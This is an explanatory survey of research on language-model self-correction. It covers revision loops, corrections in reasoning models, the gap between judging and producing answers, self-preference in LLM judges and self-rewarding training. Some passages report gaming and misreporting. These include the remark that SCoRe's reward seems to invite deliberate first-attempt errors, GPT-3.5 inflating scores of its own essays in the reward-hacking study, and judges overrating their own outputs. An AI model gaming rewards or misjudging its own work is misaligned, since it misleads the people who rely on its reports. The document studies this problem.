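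The theory assumes that CL and CS stay constant. Yang and colleagues checked this on Llama 3 8B and found both nearly constant, but their loop showed the model only its latest answer. Many loops, including Self-Refine, keep the earlier attempts in the prompt. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) kept them for up to five rounds with six models. When the models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list, helpful changes came mostly in the early rounds and harmful ones became more frequent later. Constant rates could also produce that pattern, because as accuracy rises there are more right answers that can be changed to wrong ones. But accuracy often rose for a round or two and then fell, which constant rates cannot produce as long as CL is greater than CS. In loops like these, the best stopping point may come before accuracy settles.

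Even when only the latest answer is kept, it still influences the next one. *Contextual Drag* (2026) describes how a faulty draft in the prompt biases the next attempt towards the same error. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy declined gradually over repeated refinement but improved steadily with majority voting among separate answers. In the formula, this bias lowers CS, and a low enough CS puts the limit below the starting accuracy.

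A more serious weakness is that the formula assumes every problem in a dataset has the same rates. Suppose that 50 of 100 problems are easy for a model and 50 are impossible. The model first gets 40 of the easy ones right, and revision fixes 8 of the other 10 and spoils no correct answers. Over the whole set, CL is 1 and CS is 8/60, or 13%, so the formula predicts a slow climb to 100%. The true limit is 50%, because the model can never solve the impossible problems. The 99% limit for SAT may be too high for the same reason, since the 16 problems still wrong after one round are probably harder than the 34 that the model fixed. Oracle labels don't guarantee 100% either if there are problems the model can't solve.

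*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much problems differ by running 64 separate chains of up to 80 revisions on each of nine competition problems. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B could not solve any of the nine even by majority vote among 128 attempts. On two problems, the share of right answers rose quickly and settled at a high level. On two others, it settled quickly with many answers still wrong, and on another it was still rising slowly at the end. One pair of rates for the whole set would describe none of these five problems well.

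Voting across the chains solved five of the nine problems. Revision can therefore turn a rare right answer into the most common one, a benefit that the accuracy of a single chain doesn't capture. But each revision takes two calls to the model, so a full run needs about 10,000 calls per problem, compared with 128 for the original vote.

In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) combined revision and voting on a smaller scale, revising eight answers over four rounds. With this method, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% on 500 competition problems, compared with 29.4% for a plain vote among eight answers, but it used far more compute. Leaving out the critique step still gave 55.6%, so most of the gain did not depend on explicit criticism. More rounds did not reliably help. On a smaller set of problems, the same model scored 25.0%, 27.5%, 32.5% and 27.5% with two, three, four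 and five rounds, although these differences come from only a few questions.

Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", because the limits they measured were not very high. Their formula allows any limit up to 100%, so this conclusion depends on the models they tested, most of them from 2024. DeepSeek V3.1's rates on SAT imply a limit close to 100%.

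Training can also change the rates. Yang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on examples of keeping right answers and of fixing wrong ones. On BoolQ, CL was 83.7% and CS was 57.8%, compared with 75.8% and 42.8% after ordinary training on the same questions. The implied limit rises from 64% to 78%. Both kinds of example were necessary. Training only on fixing wrong answers lowered CL to 1.3% and raised CS to 98.9%, because the model learned to reverse nearly every yes-or-no answer, right or wrong.

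## Do models trained to reason at length correct themselves?

Models trained to reason at length do correct themselves, but mostly while they are still working towards an answer. Once they have reached one, they usually confirm it. These models, which their developers call reasoning models, write out their working at length before the final answer, so they can check and revise it within a single reply without being prompted to.

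### Training with known answers

Yang and colleagues changed how a model revises its answers by training it on examples. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a model on its own answers. In their method, SCoRe, the model solves a problem, receives a message that its solution might contain an error, and answers again. A program checks both answers against the known one and scores each 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

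Simply rewarding both attempts would not teach correction, because a model can earn full marks by solving the problem the first time and then repeating itself. SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model for changing its first attempts, so that it can gain only by revising better. The second stage rewards both attempts and gives the second one a bonus for progress. If r1 and r2 are the scores of the two attempts, the second attempt earns

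r2 + α(r2 − r1)

where α is a constant, ideally above 1. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which re-implements the method, sets α to 10. The second attempt then earns 11 for fixing a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one and −10 for spoiling a right one.

A wrong answer followed by a right one receives a total reward of 11, while two right answers receive only 2. The results show no sign of deliberate mistakes, though this reward seems to encourage them. On MATH, a set of competition problems, training raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash's first answers from 52.6% to 60.0% and that of its second answers from 41.4% to 64.4%. Revision improved mostly because the model left more right answers alone. The share of problems on which it changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose from 4.6% to 5.8%.

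In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a model that checked its own work without being asked for a second attempt. It trained the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from its V3 base model by reinforcement learning alone. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the reward depended only on the accuracy and format of the replies. As training went on, the replies grew longer and the model began to revisit its earlier steps, often with a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively". DeepSeek's researchers called one striking case an "aha moment". *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% over the same training.

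*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested the V3 base model on 500 MATH problems and found "wait", "aha" and similar phrases in its answers before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero wrote them more often, but its replies that contained them were not necessarily more accurate. Training therefore amplified an existing habit, and the rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the habit was responsible. Majority voting raised R1-Zero's AIME score further, to 86.7%, so choosing among several replies still helped even when the model checked its work within each one.

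Both SCoRe and R1-Zero relied on known answers throughout training, so although the finished models can check their work without help, they did not learn to do so from their own judgment alone.

### After the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much this checking contributes. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. Another language model marked every line that stated a possible final answer, and a program compared each candidate with the known answer. They counted the text between consecutive candidates as a reflection.

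More than 90% of reflections ended with the same answer as before, right or wrong. Those that turned a wrong answer into a right one mostly made up less than 2%. Everything after the first candidate took between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes, and raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points, depending on the model. The table gives the accuracy of the first candidate and of the final answer, in per cent, for five of the models on three of the benchmarks:

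| Model | AIME 2024 | Olympiad Bench | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.6 → 90.0 | 78.4 → 82.6 | 95.2 → 98.4 |
| Magistral Small | 83.8 → 84.2 | 68.9 → 77.5 | 94.0 → 97.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7 → 82.1 | 72.7 → 80.3 | 92.2 → 97.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.4 → 78.5 | 67.7 → 73.5 | 90.9 → 93.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3 → 52.1 | 59.0 → 64.3 | 85.2 → 90.8 |

Reflection can remove a large share of the errors on easy problems and almost none on hard ones. On MATH-500, the easiest set, DeepSeek-R1-0528's first answers left only 4.8 points to gain, and reflection gained 3.2 of them, or two thirds. On AIME 2024, it gained 0.4 of a possible 10.4. Some of the corrections on MATH-500 may not be real, however, because an intermediate result mistaken for an answer would look like an error that the model later fixed. Human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of the marked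 candidates.

Stopping a model at its first candidate answer tests more directly whether its later reasoning corrects mistakes. When Kang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9% and the reasoning became 29.9% shorter. Much of the removed reasoning was probably unnecessary, because the models tended to reflect more on easier problems. Magistral Small gave an average of 9.3 candidate answers per problem on MATH-500 but 3.9 on the harder AIME 2024.

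Even if reflections rarely change the answer, training on long, reflective solutions can still help by improving the first answer. Kang and colleagues took correct solutions that stated the right answer more than six times and made six training sets from them, cutting the solutions off after the first candidate answer in one set, after the second in the next, and so on up to the sixth. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. When Qwen3-8B had written the solutions, models trained on the longest versions were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later reflection for 0.3. When DeepSeek-R1 had written them, better first answers accounted for 2.65 points and later reflection for 1.15.

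The longest version covered about half as many problems as the shortest, 3,405 against 6,754, so reflective text helped more per token than additional problems did. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflective text helps by showing the model several routes to the same answer. They also varied, from 0% to 100%, the share of training solutions that contained a real correction. Raising this share did not make the trained models better at fixing wrong answers. For Llama, the chance that a wrong candidate was followed by a right one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9%.

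Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the contribution of reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points respectively.

All these figures describe what happens after a model has stated a complete answer. Kang and colleagues count any earlier correction, such as fixing a slip in the working or dropping a method that isn't working, as part of the first try. On the 2025 AIME, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote an average of 11,823 tokens before its first candidate answer, which leaves room for many corrections. Their results therefore show that reasoning models seldom overturn a finished answer, but give little evidence of how often they correct themselves before reaching one.

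### Corrections within the working

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, examined models' reasoning from start to finish. They compared reasoning models with instruct models, which are trained to follow instructions without long reasoning, using 15 open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and six benchmarks. They used GPT-4o to record whether each of 15,282 replies contained behaviours such as self-correction and faults such as an invalid inference. Depending on the benchmark, reasoning models corrected themselves in about 21% to 55% of replies and instruct models in 3% to 15%. In a sample of reasoning-model replies, the tracked behaviours, including self-correction, typically first appeared about a third of the way through, long before the answer. Kang and colleagues did not measure most of this activity.

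Nyandwi and colleagues define the recovery rate as the share of replies with at least one detected fault that still reach the right answer:

| Benchmark | Reasoning models | Instruct models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (specialist knowledge) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| VisualPuzzles (picture puzzles) | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 45.9% | 47.5% |
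| MMMU (knowledge with images) | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| LogiQA2 (logical reading) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

On three of the six benchmarks, reasoning models recovered at two to three times the rate of instruct models. On LogiQA2, where it helps to recognise the form of an argument quickly, they did worse.

A recovery in this sense need not be a correction, because the list of faults includes the lucky guess, a right answer reached by wrong reasoning, and every lucky guess counts as a recovery. Lucky guesses follow a similar pattern to recoveries. On MATH-500 they made up 7.9% of replies from reasoning models and 3.6% from instruct models, while on LogiQA2 they made up 4.4% and 11.8% respectively. Combining these rates with the reported accuracies suggests that roughly two thirds of the recoveries on MATH-500 were lucky guesses, for both kinds of model. The gap in recovery rates is therefore weak evidence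 that reasoning models repair their mistakes.

Comparing several replies to the same question is more informative because it removes differences in difficulty between questions. Nyandwi and colleagues sampled eight replies to each of 250 MATH-500 problems. In the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, replies that contained a self-correction were right 26.7 points more often than other replies to the same problem, compared with 7.8 points in the instruct version. However, GPT-4o had access to the correct answer when it labelled the replies, which may have made it more likely to label a correct reply as containing a self-correction.

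d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, found the opposite sign. They trained small Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers and used GPT-4o to find replies in which the model abandoned one strategy for another partway through. Only 2.65% of the mathematics replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B contained such a shift, and 14.4% of those were right, compared with 32.7% of the rest. Some of that gap arises because models change course more often on problems they find hard. Comparing replies to the same problem reduced the disadvantage to about 8 points but did not remove it. Shifts did not become more helpful as training progressed.

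Nyandwi and colleagues count any revision of an earlier step, whereas d'Aliberti and Ribeiro count only a change of strategy, which may mean that the first strategy has already failed. The models d'Aliberti and Ribeiro studied also learned much less. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on mathematics rose by only 4 points during training, so we can infer little from it about a model like R1-Zero, whose AIME score more than quadrupled. Neither comparison shows cause and effect, because a correction can rescue a reply but is also a sign that something went wrong.

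Two experiments that changed the prompts come closer to showing a cause. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro asked their models to try each problem again, with a cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider", Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The model corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 correct ones to wrong ones. This is a real gain over a single answer, but they did not compare it with majority voting using the same amount of compute. Nyandwi and colleagues told the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step, and its accuracy on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro fell from 58.4% to 46.3%, so a model can evidently write as if it is checking its work without becoming more accurate.

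### The errors that remain

More accurate models may also be worse at correcting the errors they still make. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) compared how often three models corrected their own wrong answers without outside help. A DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% and a Claude model 29.1%, although both were less accurate initially. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox and suggests that a stronger model makes deeper errors. The DeepSeek rate may rest on few cases, since a model with 94% accuracy makes only six errors per 100 problems.

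The explanation is still plausible. Once a model stops making careless slips, its remaining errors come from missing knowledge or a misunderstanding of the problem, and it is less likely to fix those by checking again with the same knowledge. Kang and colleagues' results fit this, since reflection fixed far more of the errors on MATH-500 than on AIME. Stav and colleagues suggest a related reason why prompted revision helped Gemini Pro only slightly on BBEH and HLE: the model may already have corrected itself while reasoning. The paradox isn't a general law, however, since revision fixed all of Gemini 3 Pro's few errors on SAT.

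*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tests whether models can fix an error once they are told that an answer is wrong, which separates failing to fix an error from failing to notice it. Even with this warning, DeepSeek-R1 found the right answer in only 41.3% of cases, compared with 33.3% for a random reshuffle of the answers. GPT-4o found it in 33.4%, no better than chance.

Models also correct themselves poorly on open-ended tasks. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight frontier models of that year, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new trick questions without copying published ones. A panel of language models flagged the failures, and each model explained what had gone wrong before it tried again. In 85% of the retries that failed, the new question had the same kind of fault as the old one, compared with about 75% expected by chance.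 The reasoning models did no better than the others. The panel's labels agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers, so these figures are approximate.

### Frontier models in 2026

The most recent measurements come from Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, who gave eleven models 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters stand for a word or phrase. They compared the first and last answers in each model's visible reasoning. The table gives their results for five of the newer models, in per cent:

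| Model | First answer | Last answer | Wrong first answers fixed | Right first answers spoiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0 | 58.4 | 22.8 | 5.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.5 | 55.3 | 11.8 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.2 | 42.8 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.6 | 19.4 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5 | 15.9 | 11.9 | 0.0 |

All eleven models ended with more right answers than they started with, but each fixed fewer than a quarter of its wrong ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's figures are the least certain because they cover only 44 puzzles and much of its checking may have been hidden. Its visible reasoning averaged about 105 characters per puzzle, compared with about 19,000 for Kimi K3.

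Guo and colleagues also tested whether a model's earlier reasoning keeps it from correcting a wrong answer. They took cases in which a Qwen model's reasoning had turned up evidence against its wrong answer, and deleted the reasoning up to that point while keeping the puzzle and the evidence. This made Qwen 3.8 Max much less likely to keep the wrong answer (9.1% of cases, down from 47.7%), but only slightly more likely to reach the right one (15.9%, up from 11.4%).

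Nyandwi and colleagues studied seven frontier models' replies to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Replies with a visible self-correction were right 76.3% of the time and the others 62.2%, but the comparison did not control for question difficulty. There appear to be no published measurements of this kind for the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

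## Is judging an answer easier for a model than producing one?

Judging an answer is often easier for a model than producing one, but the advantage is usually small, and some models have none even on tasks where checking looks simple. Song and colleagues had 21 models from 2023 and 2024 select among their own answers to grade-school mathematics problems, and none gained as much as eight percentage points.

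They call this advantage the generation-verification gap. Let f(y | x) be the probability that model f gives answer y to question x, and let J(f) be the model's average true score, which is its accuracy when answers are simply right or wrong. A judge g scores each answer, and a rule w turns the score into a weight, such as 1 for answers that score at least 8 out of 10 and 0 for the rest. Reweighting the model's answers gives a new distribution:

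f_w(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(g's score for y)

gap(f, g) = J(f_w) − J(f)

When the same model produces and judges the answers, the gap is how much the model could improve if training transferred its judgment perfectly.

Take the model that is right in 50 of 200 samples, and suppose that its judge accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The judge accepts 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so accuracy among the accepted answers is 40% and the gap is 15 points. In general, if a share p of the answers are right and the judge accepts a share a of the right ones and b of the wrong ones, then

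accuracy after selection = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

This is higher than p whenever a is greater than b, so even a poor judge can help. Accuracy is a bad measure of a judge's usefulness. This judge classifies 130 of the 200 samples correctly, or 65%, while one that rejected everything would classify 75% correctly but select nothing.

A model with 99% accuracy can gain at most one percentage point, however good its judgment. Song and colleagues therefore also report a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement and then averages over questions. In the example, the relative gap is 15/75, or 20%.

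### Size, method and task

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models, which have not yet had training to follow instructions. They tried several ways of judging. One used the probability that the model gave to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect", and kept the top fifth of answers. Another had the model reason in writing before giving a verdict. In a tournament, the model compared answers in pairs over five rounds. These are the results for the Qwen-1.5 family on GSM8K, with accuracy and relative gap in per cent and the other gaps in percentage points:

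| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap, probability of "Correct" | Gap, written verdict | Gap, tournament | Relative gap, written verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 11.3 | −1.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 4 billion | 50.2 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 8.2 |
| 7 billion | 53.2 | 7.4 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 14.1 |
| 14 billion | 63.9 | −5.6 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| 72 billion | 74.6 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 21.8 |

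The gap itself shows no clear trend with model size, but the relative gap mostly rises. Song and colleagues conjecture that, with a suitable judging method, the relative gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power used in pre-training. Part of that rise could occur even if larger models were no better at judging. With the error rates in the example above, the relative gap is 20% on a question the model gets right a quarter of the time, but 47% on one it gets right nine times out of ten.

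Pairing different models separates the two abilities. With the other model held fixed, a larger judge widened the gap and a larger answering model narrowed it. Judging therefore improves with size, but larger models' mistakes are presumably also harder to spot.

Whether a model is better at judging answers than producing them can depend on how it judges. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 5.6 points when it kept the answers it considered most likely to be correct, but gained 1.8 when it chose answers using written verdicts. Different methods also lead to different mistakes, so combining them helps. Qwen-2 72B gained at most 2.5 points from any of three methods alone, and 3.7 when it kept only answers that passed all three.

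The advantage almost disappeared on trivia questions. Qwen-2 72B answered 41.5% correctly, and selecting among its answers raised that by at most 0.3 points. Song and colleagues suggest that a model that never learned a fact can't recognise it either. But this test scored answers only by the probability the model gave to "Correct", which was the less stable method on mathematics.

Sudoku should be the opposite case, because large puzzles are far harder to solve than to check. But even on small four-by-four grids, Qwen-2 7B gained nothing from checking its own answers, while the 72B model improved from 8.8% to 25.8%. A task that is mathematically easy to check can still be too hard for a particular model to check. In graph colouring, GPT-4 recognised none of its own correct solutions in 2023, so judging was plainly harder for it than solving.

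### How training uses up the gap

Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models on the answers the models had accepted, then repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate in models from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

This is faster than the formula for selection would suggest. If the judge in the example kept its error rates, accuracy would rise from 25% to 40%, 57% and 73% over three rounds, and continue towards 100%. But a judge's mistakes are not independent from one round to the next. Suppose it always gives the same verdict on the same answer. After one round of perfect training, the model produces only answers that the judge accepts, 40% of them right and 60% wrong. The judge has nothing left to reject, so the gap is zero and accuracy stays at 40%. This may be why the gap vanished after one round when the models judged by the probability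 of "Correct", which is fixed for a given answer, and lasted longer with written verdicts, which vary between attempts.

Changes in pass@k support this explanation. As training went on, a single answer from Qwen-1.5 7B became more likely to be right, but a large batch of its answers became less likely to include a right one. This loss occurred with the 72B model as a fixed judge, which was stronger but still accepted some wrong answers. It did not occur when the known answers were used for selection.

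Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the closing of the gap with two equations. They measure ability by uncertainty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer, and they treat lower uncertainty as better. Let S be the model's average uncertainty about the answers it produces (the solver) and V its average uncertainty about the answers it selects (the verifier). In the simplest version,

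dS/dt = −αk(S − V)

dV/dt = −βk(S − V)

The gap drives both kinds of improvement, and α and β determine how strongly each responds. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap shrinks exponentially, at the rate k(α − β), as long as α is greater than β. By the time it closes, the solver has improved by

(initial gap) · α / (α − β)

If the solver starts at 10 and the verifier at 6, and training doesn't improve the verifier (β = 0), the solver stops at 6. If β is half of α, both end at 2, and the solver has improved by twice the initial gap. How far a model can improve therefore depends on how much its judgment improves during training, and the hope of bootstrapping rests on that improvement. Sun and colleagues assume that α is greater than β, and the levelling off follows from that assumption, so the equations don't explain why progress stops.

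They fitted the resulting curves to ten rounds of training on small Phi and Llama models. For Phi-4-mini, the curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty, while accuracy on the training problems from MATH rose from 30.3% to 45.1%. Replacing some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, raised accuracy on MATH by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 points for Llama 3.2 3B. It made almost no difference whether these answers came early or late. On GSM8K, they raised Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 0.1 points and lowered Llama's by 0.8.

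The good fit is weaker support for the theory than it seems. Many processes that slow down look roughly exponential over ten rounds, and uncertainty also falls when a model becomes more confident in a mistake. Sun and colleagues' selection method also helps create the gap. Among the answers that pass the model's own scoring, they take the one with the lowest uncertainty per token, so the selected answers will nearly always look better when measured by uncertainty. In the full version of the equations, the gap can also settle above zero, which would leave a model that can still pick better answers than it produces but no longer learns from them.

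### Facts that a model can recognise but not recall

For facts, the gap between judging and producing an answer depends on how often the training data mentions them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. During training, they asked each model to name the cure and, separately, to say whether a suggested cure was correct. The models consistently learned to judge answers before they learned to produce them, but with more training, production usually caught up.

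The gap could also reopen. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models soon could no longer produce the invented ones, but their ability to judge them declined more gradually. When the researchers changed the answer in the training text, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked frontier models about share-index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor judge answers about the most obscure facts, and could do both for the best-known ones. For facts in between, they were better at judging answers than producing them. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, but accepted the right score 80% of the time when shown it and rejected an altered one 88% of the time. Increasing the model's reasoning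 effort didn't close the gap.

Comparing those percentages directly overstates the advantage, since guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right and almost no basketball scores. If the error rates applied to the model's own answers, selection would still help. By the formula, accuracy among the answers it accepted would be 87%, up from 50%. But Davidson and colleagues did not test selection, and the rates probably wouldn't carry over. The model may assign a low probability to a score that the researchers altered, whereas it has already assigned a high probability to its own wrong answer. This difference may also explain much of the contrast with Song and colleagues' trivia test, in which the models judged their own answers.

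### Mistakes that author and judge share

A judge with the same weights as the author is likely to have the same misconceptions. It may also favour its own writing, which is called self-preference. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise news articles, then choose between their own summary and one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote which. The models tended to prefer their own summaries. Quality can't fully explain this, because when two models judge the same pair and each prefers its own summary, they can't both be choosing the better one.

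GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were trained to recognise their own summaries, their preference for those summaries grew in proportion to their ability to recognise them. This suggests that models favour their own text because they recognise it, but the experiment had no human ratings to show which summaries were better. Swapping the order of the two summaries being compared also reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%.

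Repeated refinement can widen the gap between the score a model gives its own work and the work's quality. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran up to ten rounds of refinement with six models on translation, mathematics and writing that had to include given concepts. Self-bias, which they define as the average of the model's score minus the true score, grew on all three tasks. In one translation from Yoruba, the original described mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4 translated this as four rats "without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and a human rater scored the translation −11, on a scale where 0 is perfect and −25 is worst. Two rewrites later, "At this point" had become "Presently" and "added" had become "elaborated", but the mistake was still there. The human score was again −11, while GPT-4 scored its translation 0.

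A graduate student rated a sample of these translations and found no measurable improvement after ten rounds. Over the same rounds, the amount by which GPT-4 overrated its translations rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points, and for Gemini from 9.6 to 17.6. These gaps could have risen without favouritism. Xu and colleagues kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, so even if the model's scoring errors were purely random, the revisions kept would tend to be ones it had overrated by chance, and the excess would build up over the rounds.

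In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found a similar split with much better human data. GPT-3.5 both edited and judged 23 college application essays over five rounds. Three people rated each version using the same criteria as the model, and no rater saw two versions from the same series of edits. The model's scores rose well above the human ones, which fell in the last round. Of the four criteria, the human raters saw continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation.

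A second copy of GPT-3.5 that saw each essay without the earlier drafts and feedback gave scores close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came from the conversation, not simply from a model's tendency to favor its own prose. It was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds. When one saw more than the other, the difference from human scores was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads author and judge to misread the criteria in the same way. GPT-4 showed less inflation, and human ratings of its essays rose in the later rounds.

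### Favouritism or difficulty?

A model that prefers its own answers may simply have written better ones. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each judge's verdicts with those of a panel of three other models. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to Llama 3.1 70B's in 52.3% of cases, but the panel preferred them in 54.5%, so the model's preference is not evidence of bias. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, by contrast, favoured its own answers by 41.7 points more than the panel did.

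A judge that prefers its own worse answer may not be biased, since it is likely to have trouble judging answers to a question it answered badly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) took cases in which the judge had given the worse of two answers and replaced its answer with a similarly bad one from another model. If the judge chose the substitute just as often, authorship couldn't be the reason. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The effect reversed on the summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had studied, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were about 20 points less likely to choose their own inferior summary than one they hadn't written. However, the samples were small, and another model, GPT-5, decided which summaries were inferior.

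Some real bias remained, especially in larger models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B was 19 points more likely to choose its own wrong answer than another model's. Chen and colleagues had found that bias shrank with size, so which models look like safer judges depends on how bias is measured.

Newer models don't all favour their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 20 models compared answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as equally good. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest preference for its own answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference for other models' answers. The two scoring models agreed only moderately, so some of the paired answers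 may not have been equally good.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200, then rated one another's choices. Seven gave their own choices a higher average score. This preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. However, choices labelled as the judge's own scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than those labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. Telling a model that it is reviewing its own draft may therefore make it more lenient.

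Favouritism matters less than this debate might suggest when a model selects among its own answers, because a bonus for authorship raises every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. It can still do harm if the loop uses a fixed pass mark, because more wrong answers will reach it. The larger danger is that the model may not recognise its own mistakes. The control that Roytburg and colleagues used does not lessen this concern, because it traces most of the apparent favouritism to poor judgment on hard questions. On the competition problems in their tests, when a model's own answer was wrong and the alternative was right, the model still gave its own answer a 21% to 54% chance of being the better one.

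## What happens when a model grades its own answers and trains on the grades?

A model that grades its own answers and trains on the grades usually improves for a round or two, at least when measured by language-model evaluators. After that the gains tend to shrink, and in several experiments they reversed. Most of the evidence comes from open models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and few researchers have run more than four rounds.

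### The original loop

Yuan and colleagues first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset, and on 1,630 examples of grading. Each grading example contained an answer, a mark out of five and a short justification for the mark. A model had written the marks and justifications, and the researchers kept only the examples whose marks ranked the answers in the same order as human raters had.

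Each round of self-rewarding then has four steps:

1. A separate, fixed Llama 2 model writes new prompts, imitating examples from the seed data.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model marks every answer three times, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and the software averages the marks.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest marks form a preference pair, unless the marks are equal, and the model trains on these pairs by direct preference optimisation.

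The next round starts from the new model, which takes over both the answering and the grading.

Direct preference optimisation raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. For a prompt x with a winning answer y_w and a losing answer y_l, training tries to minimise

loss = −log σ( β · log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen earlier copy, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each logarithm measures how much training has changed the probability of an answer. Before training, the probabilities are unchanged, so the loss is log 2, about 0.69. With β = 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues used, doubling the winner's probability and halving the loser's lowers the loss to 0.63.

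The formula accounts for which answer won but not by how much, so a pair with marks of 4.3 and 4.0 counts the same as a pair with 5 and 1. It also depends only on the difference between the two terms, so training can reduce the loss by making the losing answer less likely, even if the winning one becomes no more likely.

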